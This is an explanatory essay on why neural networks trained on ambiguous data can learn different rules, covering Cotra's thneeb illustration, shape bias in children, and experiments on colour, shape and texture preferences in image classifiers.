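# Colour or shape: why networks trained on the same data can learn different rules

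## The thneeb example and what it leaves undecided

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure called training sets those numbers using examples that people have labelled with the right answers. The network thereby learns a rule for mapping inputs to answers, which it applies to new inputs as well as to the training examples. Often more than one rule fits the examples. If every apple in a collection of photographs is red and every pear is green, a network can sort the collection perfectly by either colour or shape. Testing the network on a green apple would show which rule it had learned.

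Researchers in machine learning and psychology have built collections like this on purpose, to find out which rule networks learn and why. Such collections also arise by accident, and the results can be harmful. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. By combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate, it could predict pneumonia reasonably well while learning very little about the disease.

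### Cotra's example

Ajeya Cotra gave a simple illustration of the problem, since retold by others, in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, a guest post of 21 September 2021 on her colleague Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes. She shows the reader several red objects of one shape and says that they are all "thneebs". She then asks which of two new objects is the thneeb, the one with the same shape in another colour or the red one with a different shape.

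Cotra expects her readers to go by shape, since people are used to treating shape as more important than colour when deciding what something is. She writes that researchers have found neural networks usually make the opposite assumption, and that a network trained on red thneebs would likely pick the red object. For some reason, the training procedure finds a colour-recognising network more easily than a shape-recognising one, and she writes, "We don't really know why".

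She also denies that the network has made a mistake. A programmer who wanted a shape-recogniser may well call the result a failure, but there is "no logically-deducible error" in it. The training set-up came with different starting assumptions from the ones in the programmer's head, and nobody can prove that the human assumptions are the correct ones. (Cotra needed the example for a larger argument, about the goals that powerful AI systems might pick up in training.)

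Cotra offers the thneebs as an illustration and reports no training run on them, so the evidence for her "usually" has to come from other people's results. Retellings have tended to make the claim stronger. *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the edited transcript of a talk, credits the example to her but uses two labelled classes, blue objects of one shape and red objects of another, and then swaps the colours. The speaker says that the network "always learns to generalize based on color".

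Networks do not always prefer colour to shape. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter and colleagues (2017) studied networks that had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and could learn a new category from a single example. They found that these networks preferred shape. There is good evidence for a colour preference in a narrower setting. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found that networks favoured colour when they trained on synthetic images in which colour and shape predicted the label equally well. Networks that start from random numbers and see only simple artificial images do seem to prefer colour usually, but it is doubtful that networks in general do.

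### What training does, and what it never touches

The network receives an image as a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel. It combines these with its own adjustable numbers, called weights, to calculate a probability for each possible answer. The label is the answer a person has attached to the image. The weights start out random, so the network's first answers are useless.

Improving them requires a measure of how wrong they are, the loss. The simplest choice is the share of images that the network gets wrong. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, write it as

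L(θ; D) = Pr[ f_θ(X) ≠ Y ],

where θ stands for all the weights together, D for the dataset, X for an image drawn from it, Y for that image's label and f_θ(X) for the network's answer. This quantity moves in jumps, which makes it awkward to minimise, so in practice most people train classifiers on a smoother one, the cross-entropy: the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. A network that gives the right label a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 on that image. At 99 per cent the loss is about 0.01.

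Gradient descent does the improving. For each weight the procedure works out how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly (the list of these answers is the gradient) and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new θ = old θ − η × gradient,

with η a small number that sets the size of the step. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent or SGD, uses a few randomly picked images at each step instead of the whole set. Cotra puts it without the algebra: each step slightly strengthens some connections in the network and weakens others, and after millions of examples the network labels similar images well.

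This procedure chooses the starting weights and the order of the images at random. A single number, the random seed, fixes both. Running the same code on the same data with another seed gives a network with different weights. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that networks whose training differs only in the seed can also rely on different features of the input.

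Every quantity in the training loop comes from the training images. These include red objects of the thneeb shape but no blue ones, so the loss depends on the network's answers to the red objects and has no term for a blue one. Two networks that give the same answers on every training image therefore have the same loss, even if they disagree about a blue object of that shape. An ambiguous training set is one in which two or more features each predict every label correctly. A feature is any property of the input, such as colour or shape, that a network can use to predict the label.

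Ordinary testing does not help much here. The standard practice is to set aside a random part of the data before training and test the finished network on it. This catches a network that has merely memorised its examples. But the set-aside images come from the same source as the training images (technically, the same distribution), so if every thneeb in the training images is red, the test ones will be too. A high score is evidence only that the network will do well on more data of the same kind.

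As a small demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a plain three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve that task, based on different features: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or position. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the experimenters broke the link between position and category, its performance fell to the level of random guessing, because it had learned to use position.

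The second set of pictures is out-of-distribution data, which differ systematically from the training data. For the colour-and-shape question, the most important kind is a conflict test, a set of inputs on which the features point to different labels, so that the answer shows which feature is being used. Cotra's two final objects are a conflict test with two items.

Geirhos and colleagues call the position rule a shortcut, meaning a rule that works on the training distribution but fails where the intended rule would succeed. This definition depends on which rule is intended, and they say that is in the eye of the beholder, which is close to Cotra's remark about logical error. A colour rule for thneebs is a shortcut if the programmer had shape in mind, but with the same images and labels, the shape rule would be the shortcut if the programmer was sorting paint samples.

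### Three colours, three shapes

In a small example, it is easy to count what an ambiguous training set leaves open. Three colours and three shapes make nine kinds of object, and each object gets one of three labels, 1, 2 or 3. The training set contains only red circles (label 1), green squares (label 2) and blue triangles (label 3). Scimeca and colleagues use this design in their experiments and call the training set diagonal because these three kinds of object lie on the diagonal of the grid of colours and shapes.

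| | Circle | Square | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 1 (in training) | colour: 1, shape: 2 | colour: 1, shape: 3 |
| **Green** | colour: 2, shape: 1 | 2 (in training) | colour: 2, shape: 3 |
| **Blue** | colour: 3, shape: 1 | colour: 3, shape: 2 | 3 (in training) |

Six cells never appear in training. A rule can give each of them any of three labels, independently of the rest, so 3^6 = 729 different rules have perfect training accuracy, including the colour rule and the shape rule.

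Most of the remaining 727 look arbitrary, but a few are quite orderly. One of these numbers the colours and the shapes from 1 to 3 in the order of the table, adds an object's two numbers, and gives the label 1, 2 or 3 that brings the total to a multiple of three. A red circle has the numbers 1 and 1, so its label is 1. A green square gets 2 and a blue triangle gets 3, as in training. On each of the six unseen cells, this rule gives the one label that matches neither the object's colour nor its shape. Nobody would intend this rule, but it fits the training data as well as the other two do.

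A real network could learn more rules than this count includes, because the count treats each cell as a single input. Red squares differ in size and position, and a network could assign them to different classes. The count also grows very fast. With L colours and L shapes, there are L² cells. L of them appear in training, which leaves L^(L² − L) ways to fill in the rest, or 10^90 for ten colours and ten shapes. The two-class version in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* is the smallest case, with two unseen cells and four possible rules. One rule classifies by colour and another by shape. The third puts an object in the first class if either its colour or its shape matches that class, and the fourth only if both do.

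To find out where a trained network falls in this space, an experimenter shows it all nine cells and marks its answers twice, once with colour as the correct answer and once with shape. A network that follows the pure colour rule scores 9/9 on the first marking and 3/9 on the second, because the colour and shape answers coincide only on the three training cells. Scimeca and colleagues prove that, in general, a network that relies perfectly on one feature scores exactly 1/L on any other. A score of one third on shape in this grid is therefore what we would expect from a network that ignores shape entirely, and is not evidence of slight sensitivity to it.

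Mixed behaviour also occurs. A network that goes by colour in three of the unseen cells and by shape in the other three scores 6/9 whether it is marked by colour or by shape. A rule picked at random from the 729 would average 5/9 on each marking, because it would get the three seen cells right and an average of two of the six unseen ones.

A single object can be enough to show which of three features a network uses, provided it uses only one. Scimeca and colleagues give the example of a small blue triangle, shown after training in which size, shape and colour all predicted the label. The triangle's size goes with one label, its shape with a second and its colour with a third, so the network's answer identifies the feature.

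If training picked at random among the rules that fit the data, it would return the pure colour rule on average once in 729 runs. Networks in such experiments learn a single-feature rule, or one close to it, far more often than that, so something other than the labels must influence which rule they learn. Whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the training data is called inductive bias. The structure of the network is one source. In the star-and-moon task, each unit of the first layer received every pixel separately, which made position easy to exploit. Geirhos and colleagues note that the design of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, would have prevented it from taking that shortcut. The starting weights and the update procedure are other possible sources.

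People need inductive biases too. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine worried that someone hearing the word "rabbit" for the first time cannot tell from the occasion alone whether it means the animal or its undetached parts. Developmental psychologists found evidence that children overcome this problem with inductive biases, one of which is to rely on shape. DeepMind (2017) described this research and used the psychologists' methods to study networks.

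### What a counterexample changes

Cotra's version of the puzzle leaves even more open than the grid does, because every object she labels is a thneeb. A network trained only on those examples could answer "thneeb" to everything and make no errors. It also needs examples of non-thneebs, and the choice of examples matters. Green squares and blue triangles rule out answering "thneeb" to everything, but they differ from the thneebs in both colour and shape, so the network could still learn to rely on either feature.

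Adding red squares labelled "not a thneeb" to the training data separates the colour rule from the shape rule. A network that uses only redness gets every such picture wrong, so its loss stays above zero and gradient descent keeps pushing the weights away from that rule. The shape rule still fits the training data. In the three-label grid, the equivalent step is to add red squares with label 2. That leaves five unseen cells and 3^5 = 243 ways to fill them in. These include the shape rule but not the colour rule.

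In the yes-or-no version, the rule "red and circular" also fits the enlarged set, and under that rule a blue circle is not a thneeb. The negative examples show that being red is not enough, but only a positive example in another colour, such as a blue circle labelled "thneeb", can show that a thneeb need not be red.

Counterexamples also have to be reasonably common. If one training picture in a hundred breaks the link between colour and label, colour alone still gives the right answer for the other 99, and only that one picture pushes the network towards shape. Photographs collected from the world tend to have a similar imbalance. Cows mostly stand on grass, and Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that fail to recognise a cow on a beach. They doubt that more data alone would fix this, since even very large datasets contain many such regularities. A larger collection gathered in the same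 way will have more cows on beaches, but also proportionally more cows on grass.

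## 1988 to 2019: shape preference in children, texture preference in networks

In *The importance of shape in early lexical learning* (1988), the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones taught young children an invented word for one object and then asked which other objects had the same name. Machine-learning researchers borrowed the design much later to run conflict tests on image classifiers.

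### The dax experiment

Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You’re A Dog* describes a session with a three-year-old in Bloomington, Indiana. The experimenter put a blue, U-shaped wooden toy, about two inches square, on the table and said, "This is a dax." Of the seven toys that followed, some had the same shape as the dax but were larger or smaller, others were the same size but made of cloth or sponge, and a few matched it in size and texture but not in shape. Sometimes the experimenter held up one toy and asked whether it was a dax, and sometimes the child had to say which of two toys was the dax.

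A single labelled object is about as ambiguous as a training set can be. "Dax" could have meant anything U-shaped, anything made of wood or anything two inches across, and nothing the child had heard ruled any of these out. When the experimenter held up two toys that each shared a different property with the original, the child was taking a conflict test much like Cotra's. Asking about one toy at a time was more permissive, because the child could say yes to every toy or to none. The toys set shape against size and material. Later studies of the same kind tested colour, the rival feature in the thneeb example.

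Two- and three-year-olds extended the name to toys of the same shape but not to toys of a different shape, even when the new toy was 100 times the size of the original, according to *Shape, Action, Symbolic Play, and Words* (Smith and Pereira, 2009; Linda Smith also co-wrote the 1988 paper). Psychologists call this preference for shape the shape bias. Ritter and colleagues, citing the 1988 paper, report that it is stronger in older children than in younger ones, and much stronger in adults than in children. Later studies found that children of 12 to 18 months do not attend to shape systematically when they extend a name, and that the habit develops between about 18 and 30 months.

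Young children's preference for shape depends on the object being named. *Seeing the Forest but Naming the Trees* notes, in its summary of earlier work, that they do not show the same preference when an experimenter shows them an object and merely asks them to find one that matches. The shape bias is therefore closer to an assumption about what names are for. It cannot simply mean that shape is what small children see most easily, because the objects are the same in both versions.

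In their review *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*, Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues, including Smith, who also worked on the original study, concede that its effect sizes, sample and statistical power would not meet current standards. *Examining the robustness and generalizability of the shape bias*, a pre-registered meta-analysis of 71 studies, still found a robust overall effect, although most of the evidence comes from English-speaking children.

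The bias varies with language and with the kind of object. If an experimenter says "some dax" instead of "a dax" and points to a non-solid substance, English-speaking children attend to the material. Kucker and colleagues also describe experiments in which objects had shoes, googly eyes or other hints of being alive. Two-year-olds learning English still extended the names by shape, but those learning Japanese, which marks the difference between living and non-living things more consistently, used shape and texture together.

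### How children come to use shape

One explanation is that children learn the bias from the words they already know. Smith and Pereira report that more than 70 per cent of the nouns in a typical two-year-old's vocabulary name groups of things that are similar in shape. A child who has learned "cup", "spoon" and "chair" has had many chances to learn that colour is a poor guide to names. On this account, the dax is an ambiguous example, but the child has already learned from examples that were much less ambiguous.

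Smith and colleagues tested the idea directly in *Object name learning provides on-the-job training for attention* (2002). They recruited 17-month-old children, who were too young to show the bias, and had them play with four pairs of objects in the laboratory once a week for seven weeks. The two objects in each pair had the same shape and the same invented name but differed sharply in colour, texture, material and size. The experimenter said each object's name at least 20 times per session.

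In the eighth week, the children correctly extended the four trained names to new objects of the right shape. In the ninth week, the experimenters used only new objects and new names, and the children again went by shape, so they had learned something about names in general and not just about those four words. Children in the control groups, who had either played with the objects without hearing names or learned names for objects grouped by colour or texture, did not extend new names by shape. The trained children also began to learn object names faster at home.

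This is good evidence that labels can create a shape bias, because the experimenters decided what each child was taught. It does not show how much of the ordinary bias arises this way, since everyday categories are much messier than four pairs of identical shapes. The standard test is also easier than everyday naming in one respect. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias in Early Noun Learning* points out that the test uses simple shapes and that the matching object has exactly the same shape as the original. A child has to know that shape is the property that counts, but does not need to see what an armchair and a kitchen chair have in common.

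### The same test for networks trained on photographs

Ritter and colleagues applied this procedure to neural networks in 2017. They began with Inception, a convolutional network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and used it to compare pictures without training it further. The last layer before the output turns each picture into a list of numbers, called activations, and pictures that the network treats as similar get similar lists.

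Each test used three pictures. One, the probe, played the part of the dax. Another showed an object with the probe's shape in a different colour, and the remaining one an object with the probe's colour but a different shape. The experimenters gave the last two pictures different labels, and the probe received the label of whichever picture had the more similar activations. The shape bias was then

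B = (probes that received the shape match's label) / (all probes).

A value of 0.5 means no preference between shape and colour, and 1 means that shape won every time.

They used two sets of pictures. The first came from the laboratory of the psychologist Linda Smith, which had used the objects in its own experiments with children. It contained 50 triples, made by photographing ten groups of objects against each of five backgrounds. The second had 30 triples, all on white backgrounds, which one author collected with Google Image Search in about two days. In one triple from the second set, the probe was a silver tuning fork, the colour match was a silver guitar capo and the shape match was a black tuning fork.

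The shape bias was 0.68 on the psychologists' pictures (34 of 50 triples) and 0.97 on the web pictures (29 of 30). Both results show a preference for shape, but its size evidently depends a great deal on the pictures. Ritter and colleagues attribute the difference to the more varied backgrounds in one set and the more varied objects in the other. The 50 triples are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they contain only ten different groups of objects.

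Matching Networks, a second kind of one-shot learner, gave nearly the same results, with shape biases of 0.70 and 1.0. They take Inception's activations as input and add a trained component that learns how to compare a new picture with a few labelled ones. When the experimenters compared 45 Matching Networks with the Inception networks that supplied their activations, they found no evidence of a difference in shape bias. The preference had passed from Inception to the Matching Networks, and training the added component did not change it.

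To see how much shape bias varied by chance, the experimenters trained Inception 15 times with different random seeds. The average shape bias was 0.628 (standard deviation 0.049) on the psychologists' pictures and 0.958 (standard deviation 0.037) on the web pictures. All 15 networks had almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, and accuracy did not correlate significantly with shape bias.

Ritter and colleagues call this variation surprisingly large, but on a set of 50 triples a standard deviation of 0.049 amounts to two or three triples. Every network developed a preference for shape, and its strength varied with the seed. The shape bias also rose and fell within a single training run, by up to three standard deviations.

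### Why this does not contradict the thneeb claim

These networks preferred shape, while Cotra expects a network to classify by colour. The two are compatible because they concern different stages of learning. Cotra's network starts with random weights and learns only from red thneebs. Inception had already learned from about 1,200 labelled photographs in each of 1,000 categories before its first probe.

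Unlike the thneebs, those photographs were not ambiguous between colour and shape. Cars come in many colours, and a network that classified them by paint would make many errors during training. Ritter and colleagues therefore attribute the shape bias partly to the statistics of natural labels in ImageNet and partly to how the architecture extracts them. The Inception version of the test involved no gradient descent. It measured which features of a new object were prominent in the activations of a network trained for another purpose.

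The measurements from the start of training fit this reading. The average shape bias was then 0.448 on the psychologists' pictures, a slight preference for colour, and 0.593 on the web pictures, so the networks did not yet consistently prefer either feature. They began to prefer shape early in training, well before they had finished learning to classify.

These networks are therefore more like the two-year-old, who meets the dax after learning many other words. The 17-month-olds in the training study had a similar experience on a smaller scale. None of these learners shows what happens if the first examples are ambiguous. Ritter and colleagues warn that anyone building a fruit classifier from a network trained on ImageNet should be careful, because colour often distinguishes one fruit from another and the network already has a preference for shape.

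### How few examples produce a preference

ImageNet is a poor stand-in for a child's experience. Children typically develop the shape bias when they know no more than 50 to 100 object names, and they have certainly not seen 1,200 labelled examples of each. Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, asked how little data a network needs to develop the bias. They modelled their experiments on the 2002 play sessions and built all the objects themselves to control the networks' input exactly.

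Their first network took strings of 60 binary digits as input instead of pictures. Each string described one object, with 20 digits each for shape, colour and texture. The network had one hidden layer of 30 units. Each object's label depended on its shape. Each colour and texture appeared as often as each shape, but the experimenters shuffled them among the objects so that neither reliably predicted the label.

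After training, Feinman and Lake gave the network two tests. In the easier one, they compared an object from training with three new objects, one with the same shape, one with the same colour and one with the same texture, to find which produced the most similar activations in the hidden layer. In the harder test every shape, colour and texture was new, as in the ninth week of the children's study. They counted a network as having a substantial shape bias if it picked the shape match in at least 70 per cent of the harder trials. With three candidates, random choice gives 33 per cent, so these scores are not directly comparable with those of Ritter and colleagues, where random choice gives 50 per cent.

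Before training, the network chose shape in 35 per cent of trials, colour in 33 and texture in 32. One would expect this, since the three blocks of digits had the same format and nothing in the design favoured any of them. After training on only twelve examples, three from each of four categories, the networks chose the shape match 80 per cent of the time.

The second experiment trained a small convolutional network on 200-by-200-pixel images of coloured polygons on a white background. Shape is harder to learn from such images because a network has to assemble it from many pixels instead of reading it from a fixed block of digits. The table lists training sets with which the networks passed the 70 per cent mark. Each result is an average over ten training runs.

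| Network and input | Labels follow | Categories | Examples of each | Training set | Matches chosen in the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, binary digits | shape | 2 | 6 | 12 | 71% |
| One hidden layer, binary digits | shape | 4 | 3 | 12 | 80% |
| Convolutional, images | shape | 4 | 12 | 48 | 70% |
| Convolutional, images | shape | 8 | 6 | 48 | 75% |
| Convolutional, images | shape | 32 | 3 | 96 | 74% |
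| Convolutional, images | colour | 2 | 3 | 6 | 73% |

The last row is the most relevant to the thneebs. Feinman and Lake also trained the convolutional network on labels that followed colour, and it developed a colour bias from six images, whereas the smallest successful training set for shape in the table has 48. Their explanation is that a network needs only one pixel of the right colour to recognise a colour category. Three numbers also describe a colour completely, while shape has no such short description in terms of pixels. A network that keeps those three numbers intact can apply them to colours it has never seen.

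This supports Cotra's guess that training finds a colour-recogniser more easily than a shape-recogniser, at least for simple images. But the labels in each of these runs followed only one feature, so the runs don't show which feature a network would learn if the labels followed both. It would plausibly learn the one that takes fewer examples, but testing that requires a separate experiment.

Some of a network's preference exists before labels have any effect and depends on how the input presents each feature, so an experimenter can easily build in a preference by accident. Feinman and Lake stored texture in a fourth image channel, separate from red, green and blue, because a network with random weights already favoured shape when texture was part of the visible picture. With the separate channel, the untrained convolutional network chose shape in 38 per cent of trials, colour in 42 and texture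 in 20, which is more even but still not balanced.

In their final experiment, Feinman and Lake made the training more realistic by using 36 names based on shape, 12 on colour and 12 on texture, roughly the proportions in a young child's vocabulary. The networks learned all three sets at once, with the shape names counting for 60 per cent of the loss. Networks whose shape choices increased more early in training also learned more object names in that period (a correlation of 0.76 across 20 networks). In a study of eight children, the corresponding correlation was 0.81. The resemblance is suggestive, but a correlation cannot show that attention to shape sped up the networks' learning of names. The evidence that it does so in children comes from the play sessions, where experimenters controlled the training.

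### Texture against shape

None of these studies had tested texture in photographs. Ritter and colleagues had tested shape only against colour, and Feinman and Lake had used flat polygons. A photograph of a cat shows both its outline and the texture of its fur, and a network could identify the animal from either.

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues separated the two in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019). (CNN is short for convolutional neural network.) They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface appearance of another, and so produced images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The outline of such an image belongs to one category and the texture to another. They asked people and networks to classify the images and counted how often the answer matched each. Their score was

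shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People overwhelmingly answered with the shape. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, answered with the texture much more often than with the shape. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because a network can prefer texture to shape and shape to colour, and the 2017 probes could only have revealed the preference for shape over colour.

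The same group then changed the training data. They repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that an object's surface no longer indicated its category but its outline still did. These stylised images work like the red squares in the three-colour grid. ResNet-50 relied on shape far more when trained on them, which shows that nothing in its architecture prevents it from using shape. In their 2020 review, Geirhos and colleagues treated the preference for texture as one case of a much wider problem, and the review made "shortcut learning" the usual name for that problem.

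In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Katherine Hermann, Ting Chen and Simon Kornblith traced much of the networks' texture preference to data augmentation, the random changes engineers usually make to each photograph before the network sees it. One standard change is to cut out a random part of the picture and enlarge it to full size. A crop from a photograph of a cat may contain plenty of fur but only a fragment of the outline, so texture remains usable in more of the training images than shape does. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found that random cropping pushed networks towards texture, while distorting the colours, blurring the pictures or adding noise pushed them towards shape.

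On this account, knowing that a network was trained on ImageNet is not enough to predict whether it will prefer shape or texture. Two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same photographs, can have different preferences because the photographs were augmented differently. Each network learns only from the altered pictures, so a feature has to predict the label in those pictures.

### The 2025 reassessment

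For several years, researchers widely accepted that convolutional networks classify images by texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute both the conclusion and the kind of test behind it. They object to forcing a choice between conflicting features, so they instead suppress shape, texture or colour in the images and measure how much people and networks depend on each.

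The older score can be the same for two networks that behave very differently. Suppose a network sees 100 conflict images and gives the shape answer on 20, the texture answer on 60 and an unrelated answer on 20. Its shape bias is 20/80, or 0.25. Another network gives the shape answer on 5 images, the texture answer on 15 and an unrelated answer on 80. Its shape bias is also 0.25, although it failed to recognise either feature in most of the images. The score compares the two features but doesn't measure how much the network depends on either. The pair question about the dax has the same limitation, because a child who must pick one of two toys will pick one even if she would have said no to each separately.

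Using their own method, Burgert and colleagues find that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, roughly the contours of small parts rather than the outline of the whole object, and are not inherently biased towards texture. Modern training methods and newer architectures, including vision transformers, considerably reduce the reliance on local shape. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and can relate distant patches to each other directly.

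The two sets of results may be less opposed than their titles suggest. Style transfer replaces a picture's fine detail, including the contours of small parts. A network that depends on local contours and makes little use of the overall outline would tend to classify a cat in elephant skin as an elephant. If the networks tested work this way, the 2019 experiments correctly showed that they neglect the global shape people use, but "texture" was too narrow a name for what they use instead. How much of the disagreement this explains depends on where one draws the line between a texture and a collection of small shapes, which is partly a matter of definition.

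Suppressing a feature to test whether a network relies on it also has problems. A network may do badly on a picture without texture because the picture is unfamiliar, rather than because the network relied on texture. If a network can use either of two features, it may do just as well when one is removed, so the test would show little reliance on either. A conflict test shows which feature prevails. This is what matters for the thneebs, since colour and shape are both clearly visible in the test objects.

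Burgert and colleagues also compared networks from different fields. Networks for everyday photographs relied most on shape, those for medical images on colour, and those for satellite and other remote-sensing images on texture. These differences suggest that networks have no single built-in ranking of features, and that the features they use depend heavily on what is informative in their field.

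### What photographs cannot settle

A network might prefer texture to shape for two reasons. Texture may have had higher predictivity, which is how often a feature, used alone, gives the right label during training. Or the two may have been equally predictive, but texture had higher availability, meaning it was easier to extract from the pixels.

Suppose that texture alone would classify 90 per cent of the training photographs correctly and shape alone 80 per cent. A network that relied on texture would be using the more accurate cue, and its preference would need no further explanation. If both figures were 90 per cent, the labels could not explain the preference, and the cause would have to be an inductive bias. Nobody knows these figures for ImageNet. The collection was not designed to have particular values, and the values change with the augmentation. Measuring them would require a version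 of each photograph with all of its shape and none of its texture, and there is no agreed way to make one.

The experiments with stylised images and with different crops changed how useful each feature was, and the networks' preferences shifted accordingly, but neither experiment made the two features equally useful. Feinman and Lake used their full control over their polygons to make one feature predictive at a time. Isolating the network's own contribution requires a training set in which colour and shape predict the label equally well, a network that starts from random weights, and a final test in which the two features conflict.

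## 2020 to 2024: images in which colour and shape predict the label equally well

In 2020, Hermann and Lampinen built training sets in which colour and shape predict the label equally well. A computer drew every image, so they could choose how well each feature predicted the label. Their best-known result concerns how strongly the networks represent each feature internally, and it took other experiments to find out whether the networks' answers depend on the features in the same order.

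### The Trifeature images

The Trifeature collection contains 100,000 images, each showing one object with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. Each of the 1,000 possible combinations appears in 100 images. The object fits in a square of 128 by 128 pixels, tilted by up to 45 degrees and placed at random in a picture of 224 by 224. A single pixel of the object is enough to identify its colour, and a patch of 10 by 10 pixels is enough to tell the textures apart, but identifying the shape takes a larger part of the object. *SynCo* (2026) pairs the images to test networks that combine two inputs.

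To make two features ambiguous, Hermann and Lampinen matched each shape with a colour at random, such as triangles with red, and set the probability that an object would have its matching colour. With ten colours, a probability of 0.1 means that shape and colour are unrelated. At 0.5, half of the triangles are red. At 1, every triangle is red, though texture still varies freely. In a grid of shapes against colours, the objects then fall only on the diagonal, as in the card-sorting data set that Scimeca and colleagues later used.

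Each of these training sets had 4,900 images and seven classes. As in ordinary testing, the validation images preserved the link between shape and colour. Hermann and Lampinen trained two convolutional networks from random weights: ResNet-50 and the older AlexNet, which ends in several fully connected layers. They kept the starting weights fixed across experiments, so these results provide little evidence about how much the preference depends on the random seed.

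### Reading a feature from a frozen network

Their measure was decodability, which is how accurately a simple classifier can read a feature from a network's activations. After training a network, they froze its weights, showed it images and recorded the activations in one of its upper layers. They then trained a separate classifier, the decoder, to name the shape (or the colour, or the texture) from those activations alone. For shape it calculates

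p(shape k | x) = exp(w_k · h(x) + b_k) / Σ_j exp(w_j · h(x) + b_j),

where h(x) is the list of activations that image x produces. The numbers w and b belong to the decoder, and only they change while it learns. With seven classes, guessing gives an accuracy of 14.3 per cent.

The decoder is linear, so it can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. A deep decoder could work out the shape itself from fairly raw information, so its success would be weak evidence about the network under study. The decoder was also trained on images in which the features were uncorrelated, because otherwise a decoder for shape could have scored well by reading the colour.

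Hermann and Lampinen first applied decoders to untrained networks. They could decode colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and from ResNet-50. Decoding was less accurate for shape and least accurate for texture, but both were well above chance. This is possible because random weights scramble the pixel values without erasing them, so a red object still produces different activations from a blue one.

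They then trained networks on sets in which only one feature predicted the label. Training made that feature more decodable than in the untrained network, unless it was already at the ceiling. It also made the other two features less decodable, though they stayed above chance.

### Colour over shape, and shape over texture

Training suppressed useless features, but with the ambiguous sets it also suppressed some features that predicted the label perfectly. When AlexNet trained on objects whose shape and colour both gave the label, a decoder could read colour from the trained network almost perfectly and shape considerably less well. In two of the three layers examined, shape was less decodable than before training. When shape and texture both gave the label, shape was more decodable than texture, which fell below its untrained level in the last convolutional layer. In ResNet-50, colour was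 likewise more decodable than shape, and shape more decodable than texture.

In untrained networks, too, colour is easier to decode than shape, and shape is easier than texture. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that examining an untrained network may therefore be a way to predict, with little computation, which features it will use after training. This part of the evidence is thin. They tested only two pairs of features, colour against shape and shape against texture, and if the preference in each pair were random with equal odds, both would match the untrained order one time in four. A match also doesn't show that early decodability causes the preference. A feature that can be identified from a few pixels may, for that reason, be both easy to decode before training and quick to learn.

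In the experiments with partial correlations, one feature always gave the label and a second agreed with it only some of the time. The network suppressed the second feature by nearly the same amount over most of the range of agreement probabilities, even though a higher probability made the feature more useful. The second feature became slightly more decodable than in an untrained network only at a probability of 0.9.

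The lower part of the order, shape above texture, is not stable. Networks trained on photographs seemed to favour texture over shape. The training objective also matters. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) used Trifeature for contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to give similar activations to two altered copies of one image and different activations to different images. Linear decoders could then read texture and colour well but did poorly on shape. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) points out that the choice of which images the network must tell apart is an additional source of bias in this kind of training.

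### An easy feature against a more reliable one

In these experiments, either at least one easy feature was as reliable as its rival, or the label followed one feature exactly. Hermann and Lampinen also tested whether a network would rely on an easy feature even when a harder one predicted the label more accurately. They used strings of 32 binary digits instead of images. The first 16 digits contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other 16 contained a hard one, the XOR ("exclusive or") of two digits, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

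| First digit | Second digit | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Neither digit alone helps predict the XOR, which is 0 half of the time whatever that digit's value. No weighted sum of the two digits can predict it either. Suppose that ua + vb + c were positive exactly when the XOR of a and b is 1. The two middle rows require u + c > 0 and v + c > 0, and therefore u + v + 2c > 0. The first and last rows require c ≤ 0 and u + v + c ≤ 0, and therefore u + v + 2c ≤ 0, which is a contradiction. A network needs a hidden layer to compute XOR, and here it also has to find the right pair among the 120 pairs in 16 digits.

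The experimenters fixed the XOR feature's predictivity at 0.9 and varied the easy feature's from 0.5 (chance) to 1. The two features' errors were independent. They trained a five-layer network on 256 strings, then tested it on new strings in which one feature still predicted the label and the other was random. The network's accuracy on the new strings measured how much it relied on the feature that was still predictive.

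When the easy feature was a poor predictor, the network relied on XOR. As the easy feature became more predictive, the network shifted towards it. At a predictivity of 0.8, the network already relied more on the easy feature than on XOR, even though XOR was right 90 per cent of the time.

The labels cannot justify relying on the easy feature. Its predictivity is 0.8 and XOR's is 0.9, so the two disagree on 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26 of the strings, and XOR is right in 0.18/0.26, or about 69 per cent, of those cases. The best policy is therefore to follow XOR throughout, which gives 90 per cent accuracy on new strings, compared with 80 per cent for the easy feature. Something other than predictivity must explain the reliance on the easy feature, which the photographs could not establish.

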